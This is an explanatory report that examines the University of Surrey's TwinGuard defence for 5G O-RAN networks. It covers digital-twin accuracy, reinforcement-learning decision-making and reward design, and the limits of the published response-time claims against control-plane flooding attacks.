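Most direct tests of this method concern jamming rather than floods of control messages. In *HalifaxDT*, Delplace, Li and colleagues (2026) built a twin of part of Halifax, Nova Scotia, from public maps and elevation data. They simulated jammers at five positions and compared two detectors. One raised an alarm when total received power exceeded a fixed threshold. The other subtracted the signal that the twin predicted and tested what was left. The twin-based detector caught 89.7% of jamming, compared with 69.3% for the power threshold, and both had false alarm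 rates of about 1%. Both detectors caught all jamming from the strongest jammer, but for the weakest, the twin raised the detection rate from 4.5% to 48.9%.

These results make the twin look better than it is, because the same computer model generated both the "real" signal and the prediction. Delplace and colleagues describe the setting as an upper bound. They also compared the twin's coverage map with one derived from field measurements of a different radio system. Even after calibration, the two maps differed by 5.6 decibels on average, a factor of more than three in power. In one park, the twin predicted too strong a signal because it didn't include the trees.

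Such errors made detection worse in an earlier simulation. In *Digital Twin of the Radio Environment*, Krause, Khursheed and colleagues (2023) placed 25 sensors in a 40-metre-square area and compared the signal strengths they measured with the twin's predictions. The twin had no information about shadowing, the random variation that obstacles cause. As shadowing increased, all three detection methods got worse, and two performed little better than chance. The simplest method, which averaged the differences across the sensors, was the best in most conditions.

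BEACON-5G, a project funded by the UK government and industry, got closer to TwinGuard's setting. Its twin runs inside the near-real-time controller, and Aijaz and colleagues put its simulation latency at around 10 milliseconds. *A Digital Twin of the 5G Radio Access Network for Anomaly Detection* (Li, Aijaz and colleagues, 2023) describes how the controller supplies the number of connected phones and three measures of each phone's signal. A simulation engine uses these, along with traffic load and application priorities, to calculate how the network should share its resources. A neural network then uses eight values from the measurements and the simulation to classify the connection as normal or as having one of three kinds of signal error.

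The team kept a fifth of its 2,505 samples for testing and reached about 90% accuracy. That may be enough for a tool that suggests which connections need attention, but it would be far too low for a system that cuts phones off automatically, since about one decision in ten would be wrong. The model also learned from labelled examples of known errors, so the result doesn't show that the twin can reveal unfamiliar attacks. But BEACON-5G showed in 2023 that a twin could run at near-real-time speed inside a multi-vendor 5G system.

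### Keeping the copy accurate

A twin can become inaccurate without any attack if the operator adds a cell, a vendor updates its software, or a new office block changes how signals travel. Kundu and colleagues call this data drift, which they define as the difference between the distributions of the real system's data and the twin's data. If a new cell raises the normal evening rate from 40 handovers a second to 60, an uncorrected twin will show a gap of 2.5 every evening, and a small real surge will set off the alarm.

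The obvious remedy is to keep adjusting the twin to match what the network reports, but an overeager correction can hide an attack. Suppose the twin moves its prediction halfway towards each new observation. When a flood raises the rate from 40 to 75 and holds it there, the first gap is 4.4, the second 2.2 and the third 1.1. At 5 milliseconds per update, the flood looks almost normal after 10 milliseconds. The system has to act on the first gap, or else stop adjusting while the score is high. A flood that builds slowly is harder, because no single gap need be large. (An attacker could also corrupt the twin's data deliberately.)

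OpenTwin has one of the more thorough methods for handling ordinary drift. A learned model first estimates which simulator settings would reproduce the network's measurements, and the system tests several candidates and keeps the best. At this stage, the simulator's median error still ranged from 14.4% to 34.9% across seven network sizes. Two filters then correct the output after every report, one suited to gradual change and the other to sudden jumps, with more weight given to whichever has recently been more accurate. This reduced the median error to between 2.7% and 6.5%. When the accumulated evidence shows that corrections are no longer enough, OpenTwin resynchronises by estimating the settings again, restarting the simulator and resetting the filters.

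Zhang and colleagues also tested the system against a separately written 5G software stack that reported once a second. They changed the traffic partway through eight runs. The drift detector detected five of the changes after one report, as well as an unplanned fault. It missed the other three, one because it happened during a resynchronisation and two because the correction filters absorbed the change. These misses are fine for OpenTwin's purpose, since the twin stayed accurate, but they would be worrying in an attack detector because a sudden change in traffic passed without an alarm.

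A second finding from OpenTwin seems even more important for security. As the simulator's measurements got closer to the network's, only about four of eleven numerical settings moved towards their true values, and the rest moved away. Many different configurations produce the same measurements in ordinary conditions, so a close match doesn't prove that the twin is right about the network's limits. The estimates of buffer size were off by more than 100%, because the buffers never came close to full in the tests. A flood is dangerous because it fills them, so a twin that matches the network on ordinary days could still mispredict when an attack would overwhelm it.

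### The cost of frequent measurements

If the xApp that subscribed to 50 base station units requested reports every 5 milliseconds instead of every 100, it would receive 10,000 a second instead of 500. The capacity to send, process and store them costs money. The controller also has to handle the load, which is a problem because one of the attacks in question works by overloading it.

An operator doesn't need the same level of detail everywhere. Huseynov, Erturk and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled KPM Granularity Control xApp for O-RAN Digital Twins*, built an xApp that uses reinforcement learning to set the measurement interval for each phone. They report that it balanced the twin's accuracy against communication overhead better than fixed intervals or hand-written rules. For security, the interval would ideally shorten where something suspicious begins, though that adds traffic just as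 the network comes under strain. Operators could also use a less detailed model. *ISAC in 3GPP* (2026) argues that a coarse twin with prompt, reliable updates may be more useful than a detailed one that is out of date.

Telemetry can also disappear when it is most needed. Kundu and colleagues note that networks often give it low priority, because phone service doesn't depend on it, and that reports can go missing during overload or congestion. They suggest estimating the missing data. That is reasonable for planning but risky during an attack, because the estimates will tend to look like normal traffic. A detector would do better to treat a sudden loss of reports as suspicious.

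Their report also proposes a trust score to help the operator decide when to stop relying on the twin. In their example, model accuracy counts for half, available network bandwidth for 30% and available computing power for 20%. Ratings of 8.5, 7 and 9 out of 10 give a total of 8.15. But a weighted average can hide a serious failure. If the bandwidth rating fell to zero and no telemetry could get through, the score would still be 6.05. Requiring a minimum rating for each component would be safer.

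### Trying a response on the copy first

A twin can also predict what a response would do before anyone applies it to the live network. Kundu and colleagues give the example of testing new handover settings this way.

In the stadium example, one possible response to a suspected flood is to cap handovers at 45 a second. If the crowd is real and 70 phones a second need to move, the twin would show about 25 a second failing to do so. Blocking only the phones whose handovers repeatedly fail might cut off very few people. The system could compare the two responses without testing either on the public. It can also train a reinforcement learning agent on the twin.

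OpenTwin's full simulator is too slow to run during an attack. It took about 123 seconds to simulate 8 seconds of a network with four cells and six phones, about 15 times slower than real time. By the team's formula for running time, doubling both the cells and the phones would make it more than four times slower. OpenTwin therefore runs the full simulator only when resynchronising and uses a quick formula to predict the effect of each proposed action, which takes about 7.5 microseconds per check.

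The formula is less precise, so OpenTwin puts a range around each prediction, based on the size of its recent errors, and approves an action only if the whole range is safe. In a test with real radios, Zhang and colleagues set a minimum data rate of 30 megabits a second and proposed weakening the signal by various amounts. The system approved reductions of up to 30 decibels and refused 35 and 40. When the team tried the refused reductions, the data rate fell below the minimum at 40 decibels but stayed just above it at 35.

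That caution is sensible for saving energy, OpenTwin's main application. Even at its most permissive setting, the system blocked about half of the actions that would have been safe, and the only loss was some electricity. During an attack, blocking a response lets the flood continue. A security system would have to compare the predicted harm of responding with the predicted harm of doing nothing, and a formula for switching off idle cells can't calculate either.

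The twin can also check whether a response worked, which an E2 acknowledgement can't prove. The fault behind the false success on Zhang and colleagues' testbed was in every handler for E2 control commands in the OpenAirInterface release they used. They also found that a command could take effect without the xApp receiving confirmation, because two versions of the E2 protocol interpret the same acknowledgement differently. With a twin, the defence can predict the effect of a block, such as a fall in handovers from 75 a second to about 40, and then check whether it occurs. Surrey's second test environment also used OpenAirInterface, though not necessarily the same release, so this check would have been useful there.

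### TwinGuard's twin

According to the University of Surrey, TwinGuard's digital twin updates every few milliseconds and links network data to the reinforcement learning agent so that the agent can anticipate attacks. The announcement doesn't specify which parts of the network the twin models, which measurements it uses or how accurate its predictions are. It also doesn't mention any method for resynchronising the twin with the network, or whether TwinGuard tries responses on the twin before applying them.

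Surrey is also a partner in ORAN-TWIN, a research project on digital twins of open networks. The project's *What is ORAN Digital Twin?* describes a replica of the radio, distributed and central units, and lists real-time synchronisation among the main challenges. This shows how others in the field think about the problem, but it doesn't describe TwinGuard.

The update rate could refer to how often the twin receives new telemetry or how often it runs its model forward. Telemetry every few milliseconds would be faster than the 10-millisecond lower limit of the near-real-time loop and far faster than the one report a second in OpenTwin's software test. This is easy to arrange in a simulated network but hard in a real one. If the twin instead runs its model every few milliseconds and receives measurements less often, it could not register an attack until the next report arrived.

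## How does a reinforcement learning agent choose a response?

A large gap between the twin's prediction and the network's measurements is a reason to act, but it doesn't determine which action to take. When an xApp sends far more subscription requests than expected, a defence can block it, slow it down or wait for another report, and any of these can be a mistake. A reinforcement learning agent learns which to choose by trying actions many times and tracking the results.

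### The decision problem

Network defence is a series of decisions in which each one affects the next. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, describe the standard way to write such a problem down, known as a Markov decision process. TwinGuard's own formulation may differ. For a suspicious xApp, the parts could be:

- The state is the true condition of the network, including whether the xApp is malicious.
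- The actions are the agent's options. It could leave the xApp alone, throttle it (limit how many requests it may send), block it, or isolate it on a separate controller.
- The transitions are the probabilities of reaching each possible next state after each action. Blocking a flood usually lets the request queue drain, for example, while leaving it alone lets the queue fill.
- The reward is a number the agent receives after each step. Penalties are negative rewards.

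The agent's policy maps what it observes to an action. Training looks for the policy with the highest total reward, usually counting later rewards for less:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

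The agent never observes the state directly. Lu and colleagues point out that telemetry is sampled, aggregated and delayed in transit before it reaches the near-real-time controller, so it describes the network as it was a moment ago. The agent also has no measurement of whether an xApp's developer is hostile.

Hammar (2026) gives an example based on measurements in *CSLE*. CSLE is an open-source platform for training agents to defend computer networks, mainly conventional IT systems. In one of its test networks, the agent receives counts of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts for each 30-second interval. Intrusions tend to raise all three counts, but ordinary use can produce the same counts as an intrusion.

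An agent in this position can keep a belief, which is the probability of each possible state given everything observed so far. Suppose an xApp has a 2% chance of being malicious. Malicious xApps send a burst of requests in 60% of intervals and good ones in 6%. After one burst, the probability of malice is:

(0.02 × 0.6) ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.06) = 0.17

A second burst raises it to 67% if the two bursts are independent, but they often won't be. After a controller restart, good xApps may all send bursts for several intervals in a row, and this calculation would wrongly flag them as malicious.

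Calculating exact beliefs is impractical for all but tiny problems. Lu and colleagues explain that deep reinforcement learning systems usually approximate them with a neural network that takes in the history of recent observations.

### Leave, throttle or block?

The best action depends on the costs of being wrong as well as on the probability of malice. In another invented example, leaving a malicious xApp alone costs 100 and leaving a good one alone costs nothing. Throttling costs 30 if the xApp is malicious, because some of the flood gets through, and 5 if it is good. Blocking costs nothing if it is malicious and 20 if it is good. If p is the probability of malice, then:

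expected cost = p × cost if malicious + (1 − p) × cost if good

| Action | Cost if malicious | Cost if good | Expected cost at 2% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 100 | 0 | **2** | 10 | 50 |
| Throttle | 30 | 5 | 5.5 | **7.5** | 17.5 |
| Block | 0 | 20 | 19.6 | 18 | **10** |

The action with the lowest expected loss is to leave the xApp alone at 2%, throttle it at 10% and block it at 50%. Throttling becomes the best choice at about 6.7%, and blocking at about 33.3%. The agent that reached 17% after one burst should therefore throttle the xApp, then block it after the second burst.

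A programmer who knew how bad each outcome would be and could calculate the probability could make these choices with just two thresholds, without reinforcement learning. Learning becomes useful when an action also changes what happens later.

Suppose the penalties in the table apply to every interval, and the agent must act for two intervals at a 50% probability of malice. A blocked xApp sends nothing, so the agent learns nothing more about it, and blocking twice has an expected penalty of 10 + 10 = 20. Throttling has an expected penalty of 17.5 in the first interval, but it may also reveal whether the xApp is malicious, because a good xApp will slow down as instructed while a flooding one will keep hitting the limit. If that test were perfectly reliable, the agent could block a malicious xApp or release a good one in the second interval with no further penalty. The total would then be 17.5,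 so throttling would be the better first move, even though blocking has a lower expected penalty for a single interval.

The advantage disappears if throttling reveals nothing. The agent's total penalty would then be 17.5 + 10 = 27.5. A hostile xApp could also slow down for one interval to pass the test.

Handover flooding has delayed effects too. A one-step calculation would count a refused handover as a saving and leave out the extra messages that follow if the phone tries to reconnect.

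### Learning the value of an action

Q-learning is one of the simplest ways to learn these longer-term effects. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it will get if it takes action a in state s and then chooses the best actions it can. After every step, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

- s is the state before the action, and a is the action taken.
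- r is the reward received.
- s′ is the next state, and a′ stands for any action available there.
- max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among those actions.
- α (alpha) is the learning rate, between 0 and 1, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate.
- γ is the discount factor, as before.

The bracket compares the old estimate with a new one based on what just happened. Say the agent values throttling after a burst at −20. It throttles, the xApp turns out to be good, and the reward is −5. The best action in the next state has a value of −2. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the new estimate is:

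−20 + 0.1 × [−5 + 0.9 × (−2) − (−20)] = −18.68

One mild outcome has slightly raised the agent's estimate of the reward for throttling. In other attempts the xApp will be malicious and the reward will be lower, so over thousands of attempts the estimate settles near the average reward.

The agent must also try actions it rates lower, or it could never correct a rating that was wrong. A common rule is to take the highest-rated action most of the time and a random one occasionally. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a live network, blocking traffic at random can cut off real customers.

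Basic Q-learning stores its estimates in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. The table soon gets too big. Eight measurements with ten levels each make 100 million states. With four actions, the table would need 400 million entries, and the agent would never visit most of them.

A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network, which takes in the measurements and outputs an estimated value for each action. Correcting the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for similar states, so the agent can respond to combinations of measurements it has never seen, although those responses may be good or bad.

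Lu and colleagues explain that the table version settles on the best policy if the agent explores enough and the learning rate falls suitably, but a deep network that replaces the table generally has no such guarantee, and its training can become unstable. Two additions help stabilise training. A replay buffer stores past experiences, and the network trains on a random sample of them because consecutive measurements are too similar to learn from in order. A second copy of the network, updated less often, supplies the value of the next state so that the training target doesn't change with every correction.

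Deep Q-networks work well when the agent has a short list of options, such as leaving traffic alone, throttling it or blocking it. Engineers usually use policy-gradient methods to choose an exact rate limit from a continuous range, because these methods adjust the policy directly instead of estimating a value for every action.

### What the reward teaches

The reward determines how much lost service the agent will accept to stop an attack. In the xApp example, the penalties of 100 for leaving a malicious xApp alone and 20 for blocking a good one make leaving one malicious xApp alone as bad as blocking five good ones. If the operator raised the penalty for blocking a good xApp from 20 to 60, the agent would face the same attack but throttle the xApp at a 50% probability of malice, and it wouldn't block until the probability reached about 65%.

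Hammar's reward for one CSLE task involves a similar trade-off. The agent gains reward for each interval in which it keeps service running and loses reward for each interval in which it leaves an intrusion alone. When it intervenes, it gives up that interval's service reward and receives a reward for intervening only if an intrusion is under way. The agent therefore does worse if it intervenes before an intrusion starts or waits too long after one has begun.

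*An Emulation-Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis* (Rawat, Bairagi and colleagues, 2026) uses a much cruder reward. The team built a software version of a hospital's networks, including patient records, medical imaging and ventilation controls. They trained a deep Q-network to stop an attacker from guessing passwords for SSH, a standard tool for logging in to computers remotely. The agent reads traffic counts from the firewalls and can block or allow an address, block or allow a port, or do nothing. It earns +1 when two important login servers have had no failed SSH logins in the past five seconds, and −1 when they appear to be under attack.

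This reward includes no penalty for interrupting legitimate service. An agent that closed the SSH port to everyone would earn +1 at every step while locking out the hospital's own administrators. The reward could also turn positive after a successful attack, because a correct guess ends the run of failed logins.

The training schedule probably makes overblocking more likely, because every episode begins with an attack and the agent gets little practice at leaving ordinary traffic alone. Rawat and colleagues report that their agent learned to mitigate the attack, but they give no success rate and no count of the legitimate logins it blocked. They present it as a proof of concept and plan to let staff review its decisions before they take effect.

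Rewarding an agent only for reducing the number of handovers would be a similar mistake in a mobile network, because the agent could earn the reward by refusing handovers to everyone leaving a stadium. Rewarding successful E2 acknowledgements would also be a mistake, because an agent could learn to choose commands that the base station acknowledges but never applies.

### Why training happens in a simulator

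An agent may need thousands of attempts to learn a useful policy, and many of the early ones will be bad. Few operators would let it practise on a network that customers are using, or flood their own network to give it attacks to practise against.

Even a realistic copy of the network can be too slow. Hammar notes that one attack or defensive change in CSLE's emulated networks can take several minutes. At two minutes each, 10,000 actions would take two weeks. CSLE therefore uses both an emulated network and a much simpler simulator. The emulated network runs the same software as the target system on virtual machinery, and CSLE launches attacks on it and records the results. From these records, the platform estimates how the system behaves and builds a simulator in which each action takes milliseconds. The agent trains in the simulator and then faces a test in the emulated network. If it does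 badly there, CSLE collects more data and trains it again. (Hammar calls the emulated network a digital twin, although simulated users generate its traffic.)

Hammar tried this method on four tasks: controlling traffic flows, dividing a network into zones, recovering compromised servers and deciding how many backup copies of a service to run. For three of them, the tests included attackers that adapted to the defence. The trained agents did slightly worse in the emulated networks than in the simulator.

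The agents also clearly outperformed two fixed rules. One rule blocked traffic when the estimated probability of a compromise passed 75%. The other rebuilt a server whenever an intrusion detector raised an alert of at least medium priority. This is useful evidence for learning but a weak test of fixed rules, because the right threshold depends on the penalties in the reward. With the xApp penalties and only two options, leave or block, blocking becomes worthwhile at about 17%, so a rule that waited for 75% would do badly for reasons unrelated to learning. A fairer comparison would use a threshold tuned to the same reward.

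### Why a trained policy can fail on a live network

Hammar did not test the agents on a production network, for safety and operational reasons. The close match between the simulator and the emulated network is encouraging, but both are models, and the simulator is based on measurements of the emulated network.

A policy can fail on real equipment because it learned a limit that was wrong in the simulator. In the earlier invented flood, the controller's queue had room for 100 requests and filled in 100 milliseconds. If the simulated queue had room for 200, the agent could learn to gather evidence for 150 milliseconds before blocking. That would work every time in training, but on the real controller the block would come 50 milliseconds after the queue had filled. Errors of this size are plausible, given how poorly OpenTwin estimated buffer sizes.

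Other software can also change the outcome. Lu and colleagues warn that independently developed xApps may issue conflicting commands for the same resources. If the agent caps handovers out of a crowded cell while a load-balancing xApp tries to move phones out of it, the agent will see results that never occurred in training. An attacker can also cause the gap. Liang and Zhang note that replayed or mistimed data can make a twin diverge from the real network and lead to unsafe decisions.

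Hammar proves a limit on how much an inaccurate model can distort the predicted total reward:

error ≤ d × γ × R ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here d measures the difference between the model's probabilities for the next state and the real ones, and R is the largest reward or penalty in a single step. The experiments used a γ of 0.99. If d is 0.01, the limit is 99R, while the most any policy could earn is 100R, so even this small modelling error makes the guarantee almost useless.

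The agents did much better than this worst case. Hammar changed how likely an intrusion was to begin at each step in the simulator but left the emulated network as it was. The simulator's predictions of the agent's score became noticeably wrong, but the agent's actual performance hardly changed. The xApp example shows how this can happen. An agent that puts the probability of malice at 50% when it is really 40% will misjudge the expected harm from blocking, but blocking is still the best choice. The test varied only how often attacks start, so it doesn't show how well an agent would handle an unfamiliar kind of attack.

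### Learning which settings are safe

If the agent has to do some of its learning on the real network, it needs a way to avoid harmful experiments. *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a method for finding a network's safe region, the settings at which it still meets its service requirements. The paper covers ordinary operation, not attacks.

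The method first collects measurements without changing any settings. It combines these with a map of which parts of the network affect which others, and estimates what some changes would do without making them. It then tries new settings one at a time, staying within the region already estimated to be safe and favouring trials expected to give the most information for the resources they use. Each result updates the estimate, and the safe region gradually grows.

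In a simulation of servers that had to respond within 50 milliseconds, the method made about 6 unsafe trials before it settled. Two standard algorithms for safe reinforcement learning each made more than 60,000. The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because those algorithms search for the best policy rather than mapping the safe settings, and they normally train where unsafe trials do no harm. Even so, a live network could not tolerate 60,000 service failures.

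The team also used a 5G testbed with four software base stations and virtual radio links. In one experiment, close to the handover problem, they varied how uneven the load on two neighbouring cells had to be before the busier one handed over a phone. They required the variation in packet delay to stay below 3.75 milliseconds. They already had 168 hours of measurements covering the full range of settings, and using these made the method about ten times more efficient than a version without them. In another experiment, which varied processing power, the earlier measurements covered only a narrow range and made little difference.

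A security team could use the same approach before any attack to find out how tightly it can cap handovers or subscriptions without harming normal service. The agent would then choose only from these safe caps.

The testbed experiments aimed for 70% confidence that every setting in the region had at least an 80% chance of meeting the requirements, and an operator would surely want better odds. Another difficulty is that the safe region moves. When the load in the simulation rose steadily, the region that the method could identify shrank from 48% of possible settings to 12%, and unsafe trials increased to about 20. A flood raises the load much more abruptly, so a cap that was safe before an attack may not be safe during one.

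### TwinGuard's agent and the word "proactive"

The University of Surrey doesn't name TwinGuard's reinforcement learning algorithm, list the agent's possible actions or give the reward. Blocking is the only reported action, and it is unclear whether the agent can also throttle or isolate. The reward is the most important omission, because it would show how many legitimate handovers or subscriptions the agent will disrupt to stop a flood.

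TwinGuard reportedly responds in under a tenth of a second. The comparable systems offer little guidance on that speed because they work over longer periods. The hospital agent's reward covers the previous 5 seconds, the safe-region testbed collected measurements over 15 seconds, and the CSLE task with overlapping alerts used 30-second intervals.

The title of Gupta and colleagues' paper calls TwinGuard "proactive", and the announcement says it can anticipate suspicious behaviour and shut down attacks before they cause disruption. On a modest reading, this means TwinGuard acts on early signs, after an attack has begun but before it has done much harm. Hammar uses "proactive" in this sense for the rule that blocks traffic at 75%, when an intruder is probably already inside.

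Acting early in this sense is especially valuable against a patient attacker. In the earlier example of an xApp that slowly adds subscriptions, a defence that detected the pattern after one minute instead of ten would have to handle 600 reports a second rather than 6,000.

Q-learning also takes the future into account, because the value of an action includes later rewards. An agent may throttle an xApp now because, in training, similar queues overflowed a few steps later. It can forecast where the present situation leads without being able to predict attacks that haven't started.

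A claim to predict an attack before its first malicious message would be much stronger. Prediction that early would need a warning sign, such as an xApp that tests the controller's limits with small bursts, or phones that report an unknown cell before the fake handovers begin. An xApp that behaves normally for a month and then floods the controller may give no warning.

TwinGuard's figure of under 100 milliseconds to detect and block an attack measures how fast it responds once an attack is under way, not how well it predicts one. A test of prediction would have to show that alarms came before the attacks began, and count the alarms that no attack followed.

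## How was TwinGuard tested, and what do the results show?

The only test result in the Surrey announcement is a response time of under 100 milliseconds in both networks. The announcement doesn't give the detection rate, the false-alarm rate, the number of runs, the number of cells and phones in each network, or how fast the attacks arrived. Press releases rarely include such details, but the response time is hard to interpret without them.

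The University of Surrey says it tested whether TwinGuard could respond faster than traditional security systems, but it doesn't report how long any other system took.

### The two test networks

The first test network was a simulated O-RAN network with several cells. In a simulator, researchers can move phones between masts, mix fake handovers with real ones and know which are which. They can also run the same scenario with and without an attack. But a simulator contains only what its programmers put in, so it won't have the software faults of real equipment unless someone adds them.

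Many network simulators jump from one event to the next and pause their clock while other software runs. If Surrey's simulator works this way, 100 milliseconds of simulated time might not include the time the twin and the agent spent computing.

The second was a virtual 5G network built with OpenAirInterface and controlled through FlexRIC. Surrey calls it a core network, but FlexRIC controls base stations rather than the core, so the set-up presumably included at least one virtual base station. This test is more demanding than a simulation because it runs real network software. An xApp sends the same subscription request that it would send in a laboratory with working radios, and any bugs in handling that request are in the software itself.

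A fully virtual network has no radio signals to fade or interfere with each other. If the controller and the base station ran on the same computer, messages between them arrived almost instantly. The network may also have been small. OpenAirInterface allows up to 16 phones per base station by default, according to Giustini and colleagues, though researchers can raise the limit.

The missing radios matter more for some attacks than for others. Giustini and colleagues ran their signalling storms on two quite different radio set-ups and got similar results. They expected this because the attack and their detector both work in the control plane, above the radio hardware. A subscription flood doesn't involve the radio, so a virtual network is a fair test of a defence against it. It is a less realistic test for handover flooding. In a real network, genuine handovers fail at the edges of cells and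 phones mismeasure neighbouring cells, and a detector has to tell those failures from an attack.

The announcement doesn't specify which attack ran in which network. A handover flood needs at least two cells and a subscription flood needs a controller, so the first may have run in the simulator and the second on FlexRIC. If so, each attack was tested in only one network, and the results from one don't confirm those from the other.

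FlexRIC is also an easy controller to improve on, since it had no rate limit until Klement and colleagues added one. A more informative test would compare TwinGuard with a simple cap of that kind. In the hypothetical flood described earlier, the hostile xApp sent 1,000 requests a second, so a cap of 20 a second would start blocking them after about 20 milliseconds. That is well within TwinGuard's reported time, and a cap needs no training.

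Other teams have used more realistic equipment. Alimohammadi and colleagues connected FlexRIC to a commercial emulator that imitates a radio access network for testing. Giustini and colleagues used an ordinary smartphone as the victim, and in one experiment they pushed the attacker's radio on a cart about 15 metres down a corridor during the attack.

### Under 100 milliseconds, or under 10?

The same announcement also gives a much faster figure, quoting TwinGuard's designer, Neha Gupta, as saying that the agent can anticipate and stop control-plane attacks "in under 10 milliseconds". In the University of Surrey's longer version of the release, her co-author Mohammad Shojafar repeats the figure of a tenth of a second.

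Both figures could be true, since anything under 10 milliseconds is also under 100, but a university that had measured 10 would be unlikely to put 100 in its opening sentence. The figures seem more likely to measure different things, such as the time taken for the agent's decision and for the whole response. They could also come from different tests, or one could be a mistake. The public statements don't include enough detail to tell.

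One figure is below the near-real-time controller's lower limit of 10 milliseconds, and the other is above it. A complete response in under 10 milliseconds would be faster than the loops this controller is meant to run. That is possible in a virtual network where messages travel almost no distance, but it would be surprising on an operator's equipment.

Liu and colleagues say in their tutorial on digital twins that the total delay of a response has to cover sensing, transport, inference, decision and actuation (carrying out the action). For security, they add, the acceptable total depends on how long the system watches before deciding and how much delay the operator can tolerate during an attack.

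### Where the clock starts

A hypothetical example, with numbers that don't come from TwinGuard, shows how much the choice of starting point can change the result. Suppose the defence collects measurements in 10-millisecond windows and needs either one window or five to reach a confident decision.

| Step | Time taken | Total with one window | Total with five windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect measurements | 10 ms per window | 10 ms | 50 ms |
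| Update the twin | 5 ms | 15 ms | 55 ms |
| Choose an action | 1 ms | 16 ms | 56 ms |
| Send the command | 5 ms | 21 ms | 61 ms |
| Put the block into effect | 10 ms | 31 ms | 71 ms |

With five windows, a block takes effect 71 milliseconds after the first malicious message and 21 milliseconds after the last measurement arrives. The twin's update and the agent's choice together take 6 milliseconds, of which the agent accounts for 1.

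So a developer could truthfully describe this one system as responding in under 100 milliseconds or in under 10. This may explain Surrey's two figures, though the announcement doesn't confirm it. Only the 71 milliseconds can be compared with the time a queue takes to fill, because the attacker's messages keep arriving during every step.

Even 71 milliseconds is slightly optimistic, because an attack might begin just after a window opens and leave too little malicious traffic in that window to count as evidence. The defence would then need another window, for a total of up to 81 milliseconds. The total also depends heavily on the reporting interval. If measurements arrived every 100 milliseconds instead of every 10, a single window would bring the total to 121 milliseconds, and no improvement in the agent could get it below 100.

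Stopping the clock at the E2 acknowledgement can be just as misleading, because the measured time may be for a block that didn't happen, given the false success on Zhang and colleagues' testbed.

Giustini and colleagues measure response time from the start of the attack until the block is in place. The response took 91 milliseconds with one attacker and 122 milliseconds with two. Their overall figure of 106.5 milliseconds is the average of the two.

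TwinGuard probably spent most of the 91 milliseconds waiting for enough connection requests to arrive. In the team's separate measurements of an unprotected base station, one attacker sent about 46 requests a second, or one every 22 milliseconds. The detector needs to see more than three in its window, and at that rate the fourth arrives about 66 milliseconds after the first. This leaves roughly 25 milliseconds for everything else, so a faster computer would save little time. The response time must also depend partly on the attack rate, with more aggressive attacks detected sooner, so the missing attack rate for the 91-millisecond result is a serious gap.

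Without StormShield, the base station would have filled up in 326 milliseconds with one attacker and 312 with two, so the second attacker evidently added little traffic. StormShield had well over 150 milliseconds to spare in both cases. Surrey says TwinGuard can shut down attacks before they cause disruption, but doesn't report how long the test networks would have lasted without it.

### The slowest responses

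"Under 100 milliseconds" could describe the average, typical or slowest response time. The difference may be large because a flood attack puts load on controllers, which slows them down.

In *RAID*, a Waterloo team measured this with an xApp that only read the address information on each incoming packet, printed it and passed the packet on. At 10,000 packets a second, even the slow cases took only a few milliseconds. At higher loads, up to 50,000 packets a second, the slowest one in a thousand took more than 230 milliseconds. At the top rate, that would be about 50 packets every second. The researchers blame the delays on competition for the processor, queues in the software and the overhead of the E2 link.

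Fifty thousand packets a second was close to the limit of the test hardware, and a commercial controller should have more capacity. But an attacker who wants to slow down a defence running on the controller has good reason to push the controller towards its limit. An average from a few runs would not show how TwinGuard behaves near that limit.

*RAID* also questions whether 100 milliseconds is fast enough. When a phone asks to join a cell, it waits for the network to confirm that the request got through. The network sets a time limit of 8 to 64 milliseconds, and the attempt fails if no confirmation arrives by then. Phones often go through the same procedure during a handover, so a flood could make some handovers fail before a defence that needs 90 milliseconds had acted.

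This would not matter much to most people, because the phone tries again and connects a moment later. The Waterloo researchers are concerned with services that can't tolerate even a short interruption, such as remote medical equipment. They moved detection out of the controller and into a programmable network switch, which classifies a flow of traffic in about 3.4 microseconds with accuracy above 94%. That time, too, covers only one step, because the model uses the gaps between packets as evidence and first has to wait for several packets to arrive.

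### How many alarms would be real?

A defence that acts automatically makes nearly all its decisions while nothing is wrong, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many wrong actions. If it makes one decision every 100 milliseconds, it makes 864,000 a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would then produce about 864 wrong actions a day, or one every 100 seconds.

Suppose that 100 of the day's windows contain an attack, which amounts to 10 seconds of attack traffic, and that the defence detects 99% of them. Then:

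share of alarms that are real = 99 ÷ (99 + 864) = 0.10

Only about one alarm in ten is real. Catching every attack would barely change this, because it would add just one more true alarm. Reducing false alarms would help far more. For half the alarms to be real, false alarms would have to fall to about one in 8,700 decisions.

The example also assumes an attack every day. If the same 10 seconds of attack came once a month, about one alarm in 260 would be real. If an operator ran a separate detector with the same error rate for each of 1,000 cells, the detectors would take 864,000 wrong actions a day in total.

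False alarms tend to come in clusters. A football crowd that confuses the detector for 10 seconds would cause 100 of them, so staff might see nine incidents in a day rather than 864. That is easier to investigate, but the people leaving the stadium would all lose phone service at the same time.

Small tests reveal very little about error rates this low. Giustini and colleagues recorded no false alarms in 12 attack-free runs of each scenario. If the true rate were 22% per run, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 12:

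(1 − 0.22)¹² ≈ 0.05

By the same calculation, showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent windows without a false alarm. At 10 windows a second, 3,000 windows span five minutes, but consecutive windows on a quiet night are nearly identical, so they aren't independent. A convincing test would need weeks of ordinary traffic, including match nights, controller restarts and equipment failures.

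TwinGuard's public results don't include a false-alarm rate, and it can't be inferred from the response time.

### Checking the evidence against a list

The tutorial by Liu and colleagues includes an example close to TwinGuard, in which a digital twin helps a core network detect and block a flood of traffic. They say that validating such a system would take labelled attacks, an explicit action against them, and measurements of detections, false alarms, the time until the action takes effect, and legitimate traffic lost. They also say that a detector based on a simple gap score needs testing while the ordinary load is changing.

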